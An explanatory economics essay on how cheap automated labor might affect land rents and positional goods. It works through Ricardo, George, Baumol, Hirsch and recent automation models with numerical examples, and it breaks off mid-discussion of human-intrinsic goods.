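# Positional goods and land rents in an economy of cheap automated labor

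## What stays scarce when machines work cheaply

The value of a positional good depends on how one's share of it compares with other people's. Examples are a place at the most selective university, the best address in town and the top rank in a profession. Land rent is the yearly payment for using a site, not counting the buildings on it. Economists mostly study the two separately, but land and positional goods are both fixed in supply. Factories can make more shirts when demand rises, but nobody can make more of the centre of Paris or fit a second tenth of the population into the top tenth. Economists call an input that producers cannot multiply, such as land, a fixed factor. They call income above what it takes to bring a resource into use economic rent. If machines come to do most work at very low cost, produced things will get cheap but land and positional goods will not, and it will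 matter a good deal who owns them.

A household whose food, clothes and software cost almost nothing would still need a home near the people and places it cares about, and the parents may want their daughter to attend a college that turns most applicants away. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026) puts the average American household's spending in 2025 at $81,905, of which food took 13.0 percent, clothing 2.5 percent and housing 33.9 percent. Free food and clothing would save that household about $12,600 a year. Shelter alone, which leaves out utilities and furniture, cost it $17,626, up 8.0 percent in a year when overall consumer prices rose 2.6 percent. Only part of the shelter cost is land rent, since it also covers the building, which robots might well make cheaper. Blair and Smetters's *Why Don't Elite Colleges Expand Supply?* (2021) reports that Yale took in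 1,346 new students in 1979 and 1,360 in 2015, while applications rose from 9,331 to 30,932.

No such household exists in late 2026. AI systems do much of the work of writing software and a growing share of other desk work, but cooking, building, nursing and hauling still depend mostly on people, and the average household's food bill rose in 2025. Some effects on land may already have appeared. Doucet (2026) notes in *Does Georgism Work?* that people enriched by the AI boom are bidding up land prices in San Francisco and Seoul. Doucet works for a group that promotes land taxes, and two booming cities are thin evidence, but the pattern fits an old theory of rent.

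### Plots, cities and machines

In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), David Ricardo limited the term "rent" to what a tenant pays for the "original and indestructible powers of the soil". He treated payments for barns, drains and fences as a return on capital. He calculated rent by comparing plots of land, which in his example yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn.

Suppose the same work yields 100 sacks on the first plot, 80 on the second and 60 on the third. As long as there is more of the best land than anyone needs, nobody pays rent for it, because a farmer who is asked to pay can move to another plot that is just as good. Once the population has grown so much that farmers must also work the 60-sack plot, the owner of the best plot can charge 40 sacks in rent. A tenant who pays this keeps 60 sacks, the same as a farmer gets rent free on the third plot. The owner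 of the second plot can charge 20 sacks, and the owner of the third can charge nothing.

If demand for food grows until farmers take up a fourth plot, which yields 50 sacks, the rent-free alternative drops to 50 and the rents become 50, 30, 10 and 0. Total output rises from 240 sacks to 290. Total rent rises from 60 to 90, though the landowners have done nothing, and the farmers on the first three plots each keep 10 fewer sacks for the same work on the same soil. Ricardo argued that rent does not cause the high price of grain: "a rent is paid because corn is high". In his view, if every landlord gave up the rent, bread would cost the same and the only effect would be to make some farmers richer.

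The rent of a city lot has little to do with soil. The American reformer Henry George extended Ricardo's argument to cities in *A Savannah Story*, an extract from his *Progress and Poverty* (1879). A settler stops his wagon at random on an endless, uniform plain. The land is excellent, but he is poor. He has to be his own blacksmith and carpenter, and he loses days travelling to get a vial of medicine. The next settler could stop anywhere but chooses a spot beside him, because a neighbour is worth more than any difference in the land. A score more follow, then a smith, a store and a doctor. The first plot grows no more wheat than before, but work done there now yields far more of everything else. Eventually the plot is in the middle of a city, with thousands of people working on each acre, and its owner would be a millionaire even if he had done nothing. The rent still comes from a difference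 between two places, as in Ricardo, but the difference is now between the centre and the edge of a settlement. George suspected that this mattered more than the spread of farming to worse soil.

Doucet illustrates George's theory with a present-day example, but does not offer it as a measurement. A daycare centre in an expensive city has to charge parents enough to cover its rent and its staff's wages, and on George's account landlords collect most of the increase in the fee.

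Ricardo and George disagreed about how better production methods affect rent, and their disagreement bears on automation. In one of Ricardo's examples, a farmer applies four equal portions of capital to the land, and they yield 100, 90, 80 and 70. Output is 340, and rent is the sum of the gaps between the last portion's yield and the others, 30 plus 20 plus 10, or 60. Then an improvement adds 25 to each yield. If the farmer kept using all four portions, output would rise to 440 and rent would stay at 60. But demand is still only 340, so the farmer withdraws the last portion. The other three yield 345, and rent falls to 30. The landlord's income recovers only when a larger population needs the fourth portion again.

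In the chapter "The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth", George argued that human wants grow with the means to satisfy them. He granted that if wants stood still, machines would simply save labor. His example is a man who once fried his own bacon and who, now rich, keeps a town house the size of a city block, two or three country houses, a racing stable and a breeding farm, and so takes up perhaps several thousand times as much land as before. People spend what they save on one thing on other things, and producing those takes land, so every labor-saving invention, the sewing machine as much as the steam plow, tends to raise rent. George concluded that if machines did all the work, wages and interest would be nothing, "rent would take everything", and people without land would live on the landowners' charity.

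The chapter also contains a more careful version. Suppose the worst land in use yields 20, and an invention saves a tenth of the labor and capital, so that land yielding 18 now repays effort as well as land yielding 20 did before. If producers have to go all the way down to 18, landowners get the entire gain. If there is plenty of land that yields 19, producers stop there, and landowners get half while workers and owners of capital get the other half. So the result depends on how much nearly-as-good land is available, and on whether people spend their savings on things that use land, as opposed to things like music or software that add little to the demand for it. In *Progress and Poverty*, George presented as a law the stronger claim that rent rises by even more than productive power, so that wages gain nothing. Over the following century, however, wages in the industrial countries rose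 many times over. The conditional version is still open. Economists have used growth models that add machines to a fixed amount of land to work out when landowners would take most of the gain, but they dispute what people buy as goods become cheap.

### What a buyer pays for future rent

Landowners need not wait for rents to rise in order to profit from the rise. Someone who buys a site buys all its future rents, and pays roughly what those rents are worth today. Next year's rent counts for slightly less than its face value, because money in hand could earn interest in the meantime, and rents further off count for less still. If rent grows at a steady rate, the whole endless series adds up to a short formula:

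price = rent / (interest rate − rent growth)

If land rents for 1,000 a year, interest is 5 percent and buyers expect rent to grow 1 percent a year, the land's price is 1,000 divided by 0.04, or 25,000. With no expected growth, the price would be 20,000. If buyers come to expect 3 percent growth, the price immediately rises to 50,000, although the tenant still pays 1,000 that year. Economists use the term capitalization for a change in an asset's price today that reflects expected future income or taxes.

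Any gain in land value from automation goes to whoever owns the site on the day expectations change. A person who buys afterwards, at the correct price, earns only the ordinary return. On a site that costs 25,000, the first year brings 1,000 in rent and a 250 rise in price, a return of 5 percent. Land prices depend on the gap between the interest rate and rent growth, so a general boom has no certain effect on them. If automation raised rent growth from 1 to 3 percent and interest rates from 5 to 7 percent, the site would still sell for 25,000. The formula fails if people expect rent to grow forever at or above the interest rate, because the sum of discounted rents then has no limit.

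### Services that get dearer without changing

Like land, some labor-intensive services become relatively more expensive as other things get cheaper. William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) divides the economy into activities where output per hour rises steadily and activities where it hardly rises at all. Buyers of air conditioners don't care how many hours of labor went into them, so manufacturers can keep cutting those hours. A half-hour horn quintet takes five players a total of two and a half hours of labor, and audiences would object to a performance that used less. Yet musicians' pay has to roughly keep up with factory pay, or people stop becoming musicians. Each gain in factory productivity therefore raises the cost of a concert relative to air conditioners, and in Baumol's model this relative cost rises without limit.

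Suppose a household spends 50 on goods and 50 on services. Productivity in goods rises tenfold, productivity in services doesn't change, and the household keeps buying the same quantities. Its goods now cost 5 and its services still cost 50, so services rise from 50 to 91 percent of its spending. The household is much better off because it buys the same things and has 45 left over, although the 91 percent alone might suggest that services had become less affordable.

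The example assumes that quantities stay the same, but they can change. Baumol also considered people who keep splitting their money evenly between goods and services. They then buy ten times as many goods and no more services, so services shrink as a share of total output even though their share of spending stays the same. Which case applies depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one thing with another when their relative price changes. When it is below one, people substitute little, and the thing that becomes relatively more expensive takes a growing share of spending. Baumol saw both patterns in the United States in 1967. Families kept paying rising college fees, while hand-worked furniture had shrunk to a luxury trade and large stately houses had almost vanished.

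This rise in the relative cost of activities with slow productivity growth, called the Baumol effect, differs from land rent. The price of a concert goes to the players, and a country that wants more concerts can train more horn players. The effect is also less certain under automation because it depends on rising wages. If machines replaced workers so widely that pay stopped rising, human services would not become more expensive through this effect.

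In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modeled modest automation in the European Union, where taxes pay for most health care and schooling. In their main scenario, machines take over a further 5 percent of tasks in the market sector and half as many in public services. Output grows by 12 percent, and if public services keep pace with what households want, government deficits widen by nearly 1 percent of the economy's value added. The Baumol effect accounts for less than a tenth of that increase. Nearly all the rest arises because income shifts from labor to capital, which European governments tax more lightly. When they held the capital stock fixed, wages fell and the effects shrank. Their result does not contradict the 91 percent, because a 12 percent gain is far smaller than a tenfold one, but it does suggest that the Baumol effect will be hard to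 see in public budgets for some time.

### Three kinds of scarcity

The idea of positional goods comes from the British economist Fred Hirsch, who wrote *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he argues that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for distinction, exclusive access or leadership, and that extra output benefits people less as such desires become more important. His definition covers goods, services and jobs that are "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or "subject to congestion or crowding through more extensive use", as his son Donald Hirsch quotes from the book in *Note Biografiche*. Fred Hirsch contrasted these with the material economy, in which supply can grow indefinitely.

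That definition is broad enough to cover a crowded road, a view of the sea and the presidency of a company, which have little in common besides being hard to multiply. The blog review *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016) objects to this breadth and picks out Hirsch's treatment of college, where employers come to ask for a degree for jobs that once took only a high school diploma. Donald Hirsch similarly concedes that although a degree helps its holder get ahead of others, it is only partly positional if education also makes the whole workforce more productive. When the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put its course materials online, it stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education. This made the information free without adding any places. A narrower definition therefore counts a good as positional only so far as its value depends on comparison with what others have.

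Goods can be scarce for physical, legal or social reasons, which differ in whether more machines or a new law could relieve the scarcity. Land near a given station is physically scarce. Neither machines nor laws can create more ground within ten minutes' walk of it, though taller buildings and faster trains let more people use the ground there is. Legal scarcity exists because a rule limits supply, as with zoning that forbids a fourth storey, patents and licences to practise. Machines could supply more if the law allowed it, so a legislature could end the scarcity. George distinguished patents from land and called the profits from patents "the returns of monopoly". Social scarcity comes from rank, and neither more production nor a new law can put more than a tenth of people in the top tenth. A flat in a sought-after district is usually scarce for all three reasons, because the ground is limited,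 the council may refuse planning permission and the address impresses people.

Places at selective colleges may be scarce because the colleges choose to limit them, even though a full campus looks like a physical limit. Blair and Smetters found that between 1990 and 2015 enrollment grew by 61 percent at the least selective quarter of American colleges but by only 7 percent at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale together. The law does not generally stop elite colleges from growing. In Blair and Smetters's model, colleges that cared only about their students' ability would admit a larger share of applicants as demand rose. The admission rate falls only if a college also cares about how selective it is compared with its rivals. They infer this motive from enrollment and admission figures rather than direct observation, but they also tested other explanations, such as lack of space, and found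 that these did not fit the data. When Yale added about 200 places in 2017, an increase of 15 percent, its admission rate still fell from 6.8 to 6.7 percent.

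## Models of production: machines added to a fixed amount of land

Henry George claimed that rent would take everything once machines did all the work. Economists have since modeled the question mathematically. They mostly agree on the algebra but make different assumptions about whether production needs land and how well producers can manage with less of it when it becomes expensive.

### One more machine worker

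Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, imagined a machine that can do any job a person can do, and wrote the economy's output as

Y = F(K, H + M)

H is the number of human workers, M the number of machine workers and K the quantity of whatever else production needs. Since only the sum H + M enters the formula, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than a machine, and both earn the same wage. Two standard assumptions complete the model. Doubling every input doubles output, and competition pays each input what its last unit adds. It follows that the payments use up output exactly:

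(H + M) × wage + K × return on K = Y

When one more machine goes to work, output rises by what a worker adds, which is the wage, and the machine's owner collects all of it. With more workers sharing the same K, a further worker would add slightly less than before, so the wage falls. A further unit of K would add slightly more, so its return rises. Since the machine's owner receives all the new output, the owners of K gain exactly what the existing workers lose.

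In Korinek and Stiglitz's proof, K stands for capital, but the proof also works if K is any other input, including land. Suppose 100 units of land and 100 people produce 100 units of output, of which landowners get 20 and the people get 80, or 0.80 each. If land and labor combine in the way economists most often assume, adding one machine worker raises output to 100.80. The machine's owner gets 0.80, the 100 people together lose 0.16, and landowners gain 0.16.

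Each new machine lowers the wage that both human workers and existing machines earn, so once there are many machines, their owners bear part of the loss. Human workers therefore lose less in total than landowners gain. Korinek and Stiglitz concluded that such machines could leave everyone better off if governments taxed the fixed factor, whose quantity a tax can't reduce, and redistributed the revenue.

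That result holds in the short run, before investors can build more K. If K consists of factories and equipment, investors add to it as machine workers multiply, so each worker has as much equipment as before and the wage need not fall. Output grows exponentially while human pay stays constant, so people's share of income shrinks towards zero, though they become no poorer. Korinek and Stiglitz thought workers could accept this if they cared only about their absolute income, which is doubtful where positional goods matter.

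Land changes the result because nobody can build more of it. Employers and machine owners bid against each other for land, human wages fall, and "the owners of non-reproducible factors absorb all the rents".

Korinek and Stiglitz added that rising land rents can hurt workers even if production uses no land, because people also need land to live on. If rents double, someone who earns 100 and spends 30 on rent needs 130 to live as before, even if the wage still buys as much food and clothing. They suggested that in a city, rich people living off their assets might take the homes near the center, leaving workers with cheaper homes at the edge and longer commutes.

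### Nine hundred machine workers

How much landowners gain from a large number of machines depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between land and labor. One formula lets it vary while everything else stays the same:

output = (0.2 × land^x + 0.8 × workers^x)^(1/x), where x = 1 − 1/elasticity

At an elasticity of one, x is zero and the formula becomes land^0.2 × workers^0.8, where 0.2 is land's weight. With 100 units of land and 100 people, output is 100 and landowners receive 20 in every version. Then investors add 900 machine workers, so 1,000 workers share the same land.

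| | Before | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 357 | 631 | 745 |
| Landowners' income | 20 | 255 | 126 | 55 |
| Land's share of output | 20% | 71% | 20% | 7% |
| Wage | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Income of the 100 people | 80 | 10 | 50 | 69 |
| Income of the 900 machines' owners | – | 92 | 454 | 622 |

Landowners' income divided by all workers' income equals 0.2/0.8 times (land/workers)^x. Before the machines arrive, land/workers is 1, so the ratio is one to four whatever the value of x. Afterwards land/workers is 0.1, so the ratio depends on x.

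At an elasticity of one, x is zero, the ratio stays at one to four, and land's share of output stays at 20 percent. Output is 6.3 times as large, so landowners' income rises from 20 to 126. Each worker has a tenth as much land as before, and the wage falls by more than a third.

When the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, x is −1 and the ratio of land's share of output to labor's rises to about two and a half to one. Extra workers add little output on the same land, so producers keep bidding for land, and landowners receive 71 percent of output. More machines would hardly help, since output in this version can never exceed 500, however many workers there are.

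At an elasticity of 2, x is one half and the ratio falls to about 0.08. Workers are now a good substitute for land, so land's share shrinks to 7 percent. Its income still rises from 20 to 55, because total income grows from 100 to 745. Landowners can therefore grow richer even as land's share of national income falls, and wages can fall a little at the same time.

In all three cases wages fall and land rents rise, but one person may receive both. If the 100 workers owned the land in equal shares, their combined income would rise from 100 to 265 in the case with the lowest wage.

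The number 900 was arbitrary, and in a real economy it would depend on cost. If a machine worker costs 0.50 a year in financing and repairs, investors add machines until the wage falls to 0.50. At an elasticity of one, they stop after about 950, and landowners get 131. At an elasticity of 0.5, the wage drops so fast that they stop after only about 130, and landowners get 68. So when land is hard to replace, landowners get a large share of a boom that the shortage of land has cut short. At an elasticity of 2, the wage never falls below 0.64, so investors never stop, and land does not limit growth. The return of scarcity that Korinek and Stiglitz described therefore requires either an elasticity of one or less, or machines that cost too much for investors to keep adding them indefinitely.

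The algebra doesn't determine the elasticity. It also treats all land as alike, although a farmer can replace some acres with fertilizer and a shopkeeper has no such substitute for a location with foot traffic. To find out which column is most accurate, economists have to look at how land's share changed as other inputs grew. Long records of rents and wages offer some evidence.

### Models in which capital takes the income

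Other economists have modeled full automation with only a small role for landowners. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do the tasks below a level of difficulty that rises steadily, and people can do every task. The tasks are poor substitutes for each other, as cooking is for washing-up, so those that still need people limit how much the automated ones can add to output.

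As long as machines and equipment are plentiful relative to the tasks they can do, labor is scarce and a worker earns more than a machine. Automation at first raises wages because it makes the economy more productive, but each newly automated task also pushes its workers into the shrinking set of remaining tasks. Once the automated fraction of tasks reaches capital's share of the combined stock of capital and labor, labor is no longer scarce and a worker earns the same as a machine. If the two stocks are equal, this happens when half of all tasks are automated. If there is ten times as much capital as labor, it happens at ten elevenths. In a simulation of the second case, wages rise until about 80 percent of tasks are automated and then fall by about 85 percent.

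Growth and wages then depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to saving. If machines take over a small enough constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow forever at roughly the historical rate of 2 percent a year. If machines can do every task within 20 years, growth reaches 18 percent a year, but wages collapse before the 20 years are up and stay level with the return on capital. If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, wages collapse, but investors keep building, and after about nine years labor is scarce enough for wages to rise again. All the gains that don't go to workers go to the owners of capital (computers, robots, power plants and factories), because the model so far includes no other assets.

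Korinek and Suh then added a fixed factor, representing minerals, space or energy, that receives a constant 10 percent of output. Each new machine has to share the same fixed factor, so the return on machines falls as they accumulate. Savers stop adding machines once the return only just covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting, but automation continues and eventually outpaces the accumulation of capital. In the scenario where wages had previously risen forever, they now peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years people earn no more than machines.

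The owners of the fixed factor receive 10 percent at both the start and the end, because Korinek and Suh assumed an elasticity of one between the fixed factor and everything else. The fixed factor hurts workers by slowing investment, without raising its owners' share. With an elasticity of 0.5, their share would rise, as in the table above. The stagnation also depends on general technology not improving. In a separate extension without a fixed factor, machines do research as well as production, and the returns to every input rise, including wages.

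*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* leaves out land. Edhan and Hellman (2026) asked how a society pays for automation if automation shrinks the wages from which workers save. In their model, output comes from physical capital, human labor and "artificial labour", which works like a person but can be bought and accumulated like a machine. They defined breakaway as the point where the owners of capital and artificial labor save enough to maintain the machines and finance further automation.

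Suppose output is 100, of which capital earns 33, artificial labor 40 and people 27. If owners save 30 percent of their income, they have about 22 to invest. If upkeep and the next round of automation cost 20, they no longer need workers' savings. Moving more tasks to machines can strengthen the owners' position even if it lowers total output, because it shifts income toward people who reinvest in machines. With capital earning a third of output, a larger stock of artificial labor lowers total human pay only if the elasticity of substitution between artificial and human labor exceeds 3.

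Edhan and Hellman assumed that saving can increase every input to production except labor. This assumption rules out George's outcome, so their result is not evidence against it. The result does show that owners of machines may end up with a lot of money to invest, and some would presumably want to buy land.

### Inventions that save land

High land rents give inventors a reason to find ways to use less land. Korinek and Stiglitz drew on a theory from the 1960s in which inventors concentrate on whichever input accounts for the largest share of costs. As long as wages make up most of income, inventors look for ways to save labor. If machines make labor cheap and the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs is below one, land's share of income keeps growing, and in the long run all technical progress goes into getting more out of each acre. The economy then grows as fast as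 that kind of progress allows.

In the gloomiest column of the table, inventions that make land more productive raise the wage at every step but raise landowners' income only at first. At an elasticity of 0.5, with 900 machines at work, landowners took 255 of an output of 357 and the wage was 0.10. If inventions let each acre do the work of two, output rises to 556, the wage to 0.25 and landowners' income to 309. When each acre does the work of four, the wage reaches 0.47 and landowners' income falls to 296. When each does the work of eight, the wage is 0.73, not far below its level before the machines came, and landowners' income is 227.

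The theory doesn't cover how hard such inventions are to make. Better seed can raise an acre's wheat yield, and a taller building can fit more people on the same plot, but substitutes for a quiet beach or a shop on the busiest corner are less obvious. Inventors also need a way to get paid. Korinek and Stiglitz say the process the theory describes would limit the fall in labor's share only "if the world works as these models suggest".

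### Rent and distance from the center

Faster travel saves land in a different way, by making distant land a better substitute for land near the center. Economists usually analyze this with a simplified city where all jobs are at one central point. Households are alike, and each rents an identical plot and travels to the center every day. Households won't rent distant plots without a discount, so rents adjust until the discount equals the extra cost of travel and every household pays the same total for rent and travel.

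Suppose travel costs 500 a year for each kilometer from the center, the city ends at 20 kilometers, and farmers beyond that pay 1,000 a year for a plot. A plot at the edge then rents for 1,000 a year, one halfway out for 6,000, and one at the center for 1,000 + 20 × 500, or 11,000. Every household pays 11,000 a year in rent and travel combined.

Now automated cars halve the cost of travel to 250 per kilometer. What happens next depends on whether people move in.

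| | Before | Same population | Newcomers until costs return to 11,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent at the center | 11,000 | 6,000 | 11,000 |
| Rent at 10 km | 6,000 | 3,500 | 8,500 |
| Rent at 20 km | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Edge of the city | 20 km | 20 km | 40 km |
| Household's rent plus travel | 11,000 | 6,000 | 11,000 |

If the population stays the same, the rent curve flattens and its peak drops by nearly half. Each household saves 5,000 a year. A household at the center, which never had to travel, saves it all on rent, while one at the edge saves it all on travel. Total rent above what farmers would pay falls by half, and tenants get all the benefit.

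If people from elsewhere move in until the city is no cheaper to live in than before, its edge moves out to 40 kilometers, onto former farmland, and its population quadruples. Rent at the center returns to 11,000, and total rent above the farming level is four times what it was, so landowners get the entire gain.

The first outcome is closer to what a whole country should expect. A single city with cheap travel can grow by drawing people from other cities, but if every city gets the same cars at once, there aren't enough people for all of them to quadruple in population. Households may still spend some of their savings on larger gardens, which pushes the city's edge outward, so owners of nearby farmland gain and central owners lose. Where the law forbids building on that farmland, the edge can't move.

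The model has a more basic limitation for an economy of cheap machines, because its households choose where to live based on their commute. If few people had jobs, commuting would no longer explain why one address costs more than another. People would still pay to live near friends, good hospitals or the sea, and possibly near rich people. Automated cars make a restaurant district easier to reach from farther away, but easier travel does little to reduce a street's prestige. The rich residents in Korinek and Stiglitz's example might stay in the center for the prestige alone.

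### Rising rents and falling land prices

The price of a site depends on the gap between the interest rate and rent growth. Suppose a site rents for 1,000 and sells for 25,000, as before, and automation raises its rent growth from 1 to 3 percent and interest rates from 5 to 9 percent. The gap widens from 4 to 6 percentage points, and the price falls to 16,667.

Automation raises the owner's income in every later year, but anyone who sells now loses a third of the site's old value. The price then grows 3 percent a year along with the rent, and takes about 21 years to reach the level it would have had without automation. An heir who keeps the land gains, but the fall in price could ruin a buyer who borrowed most of the 25,000.

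The reason to expect higher interest rates comes from how people save. Those who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to put money aside today and some reason to borrow against the future, so lenders can ask for more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used the standard formula for this:

real interest rate = impatience + growth of consumption / s

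Impatience is the interest rate people would demand just for waiting, and s measures how willing they are to shift spending from one year to another. With impatience at 1 percent and s equal to one, growth of 1 percent gives a real interest rate of 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent, the paper's benchmark for AI on the scale of the industrial revolution, gives a rate of 31 percent. A serious risk that AI will kill everyone would also raise interest rates, since people have less reason to save if they may not live to use their savings.

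They wrote that the value of land "could skyrocket" if AI replaces labor but can't replace land, though they called that condition highly uncertain. They also noted that higher interest rates and the danger of extinction would both lower land prices.

Chow and colleagues checked the formula by comparing professional growth forecasts with real interest rates, using inflation-protected bonds and surveys covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their long-run growth forecast by one percentage point, real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, 0.53 on average. Changes in growth forecasts accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in rates. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the relationship at about one for one and said the best studies of individual behavior imply that rates rise by more than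 growth does.

This range is wide enough to change whether faster growth raises land prices. If economic growth speeds up by 4 points, rates rise one for one to 9 percent, and rents keep pace with the economy at 5 percent growth, the gap is still 4 points and the price of the 25,000 site doesn't change. If rates rise by only 0.53 for each point of growth, to about 7.1 percent, the price nearly doubles to 47,000. But if rents lag behind the economy, as they would if producers could easily use less land, the price is about 24,000 even at the lower rate. Estimating future land prices therefore requires at least two poorly known elasticities, one for replacing land and one for shifting spending over time.

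Interest rates could also fall. An abstract by Caleb Maresca of New York University, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes a model in which growth accelerates from 2 to 11 percent a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls to almost zero. Despite the growth, households that own few shares may expect to consume less as machines take over their work, so they want safe savings and accept a low return. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to over 20 percent.

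Land prices would then depend heavily on which of the two rates applies. Offices in a city whose economy relies on AI firms would carry much of the risk of shares, so buyers might discount their rents at 20 percent or more. If buyers saw farmland as a safe asset whose rent would rise slowly whatever happened, the price formula with a safe rate near zero would give no finite price, which in practice means a very high one.

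Bond markets so far don't fit the simple prediction that interest rates will rise. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, followed US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The declines clustered around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. For the site priced at 25,000, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the interest rate, with unchanged rent growth, raises the price by about 640.

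Andrews and Farboodi could not tell why rates fell. Investors may have lowered their estimate of future growth or of an extreme outcome, but rates would also fall if AI's gains went to wealthy people who save a lot, or if good news about AI made government debt look safer. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the real rate that investors expect in the long run, after temporary disturbances have passed. Estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020, but they fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the three-day windows around AI releases. The two results are not independent, because Christensen and Rudebusch chose dates using Andrews and Farboodi's method. Neither study shows how markets would respond if growth actually jumped.

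Land can also sell for more than all its future rents are worth. Hirano and Toda (2024) note that land-intensive industries have shrunk as a share of output and employment, while real estate still makes up more than half of household wealth in major countries. In their model, young workers save for old age by buying land. If labor productivity grows faster than land productivity, and producers can easily replace land with other inputs, rents lag behind while savings grow with wages and push land prices above the value of future rents. In an economy where machines do most of the work, wages could no longer support that demand for land. It would depend on how much of their income the machines' owners chose to put into land.

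## Models of demand: what people buy as goods become cheap

The share of income that machine owners would put into land depends partly on what else they want to buy. If clothes and software cost a hundredth of today's prices, households could spend the savings on better locations and bid up rents, or they could buy so much more clothing and software that they had none of the savings left for rent. Korinek and Stiglitz's formula has only one kind of output, so it can't distinguish between these cases. Other economists have started from what people want and how quickly they get enough of it.

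### Money left over for land

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) described an economy in which people consume three things: an automated good, such as clothing; a good in fixed supply, such as land; and a basic resource that they can use directly or turn into the automated good. One unit of the resource makes A units of the automated good, so the automated good's price, measured in units of the resource, is 1/A. As machines improve, A rises and this price falls. The total amount of the resource never changes.

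Song assumed that people spend c units on land for every unit of the resource they use directly, however rich they are. Any of the resource that they don't use directly goes into making the automated good. So:

spending on land = c × resource used directly

resource used directly = total resource − spending on the automated good

Substituting the second line into the first gives Song's main result, that spending on land is a constant times whatever people do not spend on the automated good. Spending on land doesn't use up any of the resource, because the money goes to landowners, who spend it in turn.

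Suppose the economy has 100 units of the resource, c is one, and people spend 60 on clothing, which leaves 40 for land. Clothing then becomes much cheaper. If people cut their spending on it to 20, spending on land rises to 80. If they buy so much more clothing that they spend 75 on it, spending on land falls to 25.

Which case applies depends on how quickly people tire of the automated good as they buy more of it. Suppose the price of shirts falls by 1 percent and people buy 1 percent more, so they spend the same as before. If the last shirt is now worth 1 percent less to them, it is just worth its price, and they stop there. If it is worth 2 percent less, they have bought too many, so they cut back and their total spending falls. If it is worth only half a percent less, they keep buying and their total spending rises. The curvature of utility is the percentage by which the last unit's value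 falls when the quantity rises by 1 percent. Rent rises when curvature is above one, falls when it is below one and does not change when it is exactly one. When curvature is above one, each doubling of the quantity cuts the value of the last unit by more than half.

Song's paper discloses that AI tools did much of its algebra, but both results are short enough to check by hand. Its simulation gives each person 10 units of the resource and one unit of land, and lowers the price of the automated good 100,000-fold. Solving Song's equations at both ends gives these values:

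| Curvature | Spending on the automated good | Price of land | Change in price of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.23 → 9.95 | 3.77 → 0.05 | −3.716 |
| 1 | 6.67 → 6.67 | 3.33 → 3.33 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 7.22 → 0.09 | 2.78 → 9.91 | +7.131 |

At a curvature of 1.8, people buy about 1,200 times as much of the automated good and spend almost nothing on it. At 0.6, they buy about 160,000 times as much and spend nearly everything they have on it. Song chose these curvatures to illustrate the test and did not estimate them from data.

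The prices in the table are in units of the basic resource. In units of the automated good, land gets far more expensive at every curvature, and even at 0.6 its price rises from 0.38 units to about 500. If the resource is a day of human time, land at that curvature becomes cheaper for someone who still earns a day's wage, but someone living on a fixed allowance of automated goods can't afford any. The table also assumes that the total amount of the basic resource is fixed. If machines could multiply it too, spending on land would grow with it at any curvature.

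### Computer chips with and without a lasting rent

Chips are scarce in 2026, and some people expect chip owners to collect rent as landowners do. Song compared two ways a fixed stock of chips could limit production.

In one version of Song's model, chips work together with other resources, and chip owners receive 35 percent of what buyers pay for the output. Better technology lets the same chips produce a given amount with less of everything else, so the total cost of that amount falls towards zero, and chip owners' income falls with it. In the simulation, their income drops from 64.28 to 0.00000378, shrinking by a factor of about 35 with each tenfold improvement in technology. But Song assumed that buyers want a fixed amount of output. If lower prices lead them to buy so much more that they spend more in total, chip owners' income rises, so the curvature test applies to chips as well.

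In the other version, the chips can process only a fixed amount of work, however cheap the other resources become. Suppose they can supply 100 units and buyers will pay 6 for the hundredth. If the other costs are 2 a unit, chip owners collect 400. If those costs fall to nearly nothing, the price stays at about 6 and the owners collect almost 600. Song's simulated rent also rises, from 445.50 to 606.53.

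For decades, computing looked more like the version in which rent vanishes. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell in June 2026, noted that the share of the economy spent on computing had fallen while the number of transistors grew enormously. But he added that the H100, an AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips were available. He attributed this to smarter models, which give chips more valuable work to do. A rise in one chip's rental price over three years could also reflect a shortage that new factories will end.

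### Spending on people

As goods become cheap, people can spend the money they save on land or on human-intrinsic goods, meaning goods and services that buyers value partly because a person provides them. Imas, who teaches at the University of Chicago and directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, expects much of that money to go to human-intrinsic goods. Imas's *What will be scarce?* (2026) opens with Starbucks. Making coffee is easy to automate, and Starbucks had been cutting staff and adding machines. Its managers then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

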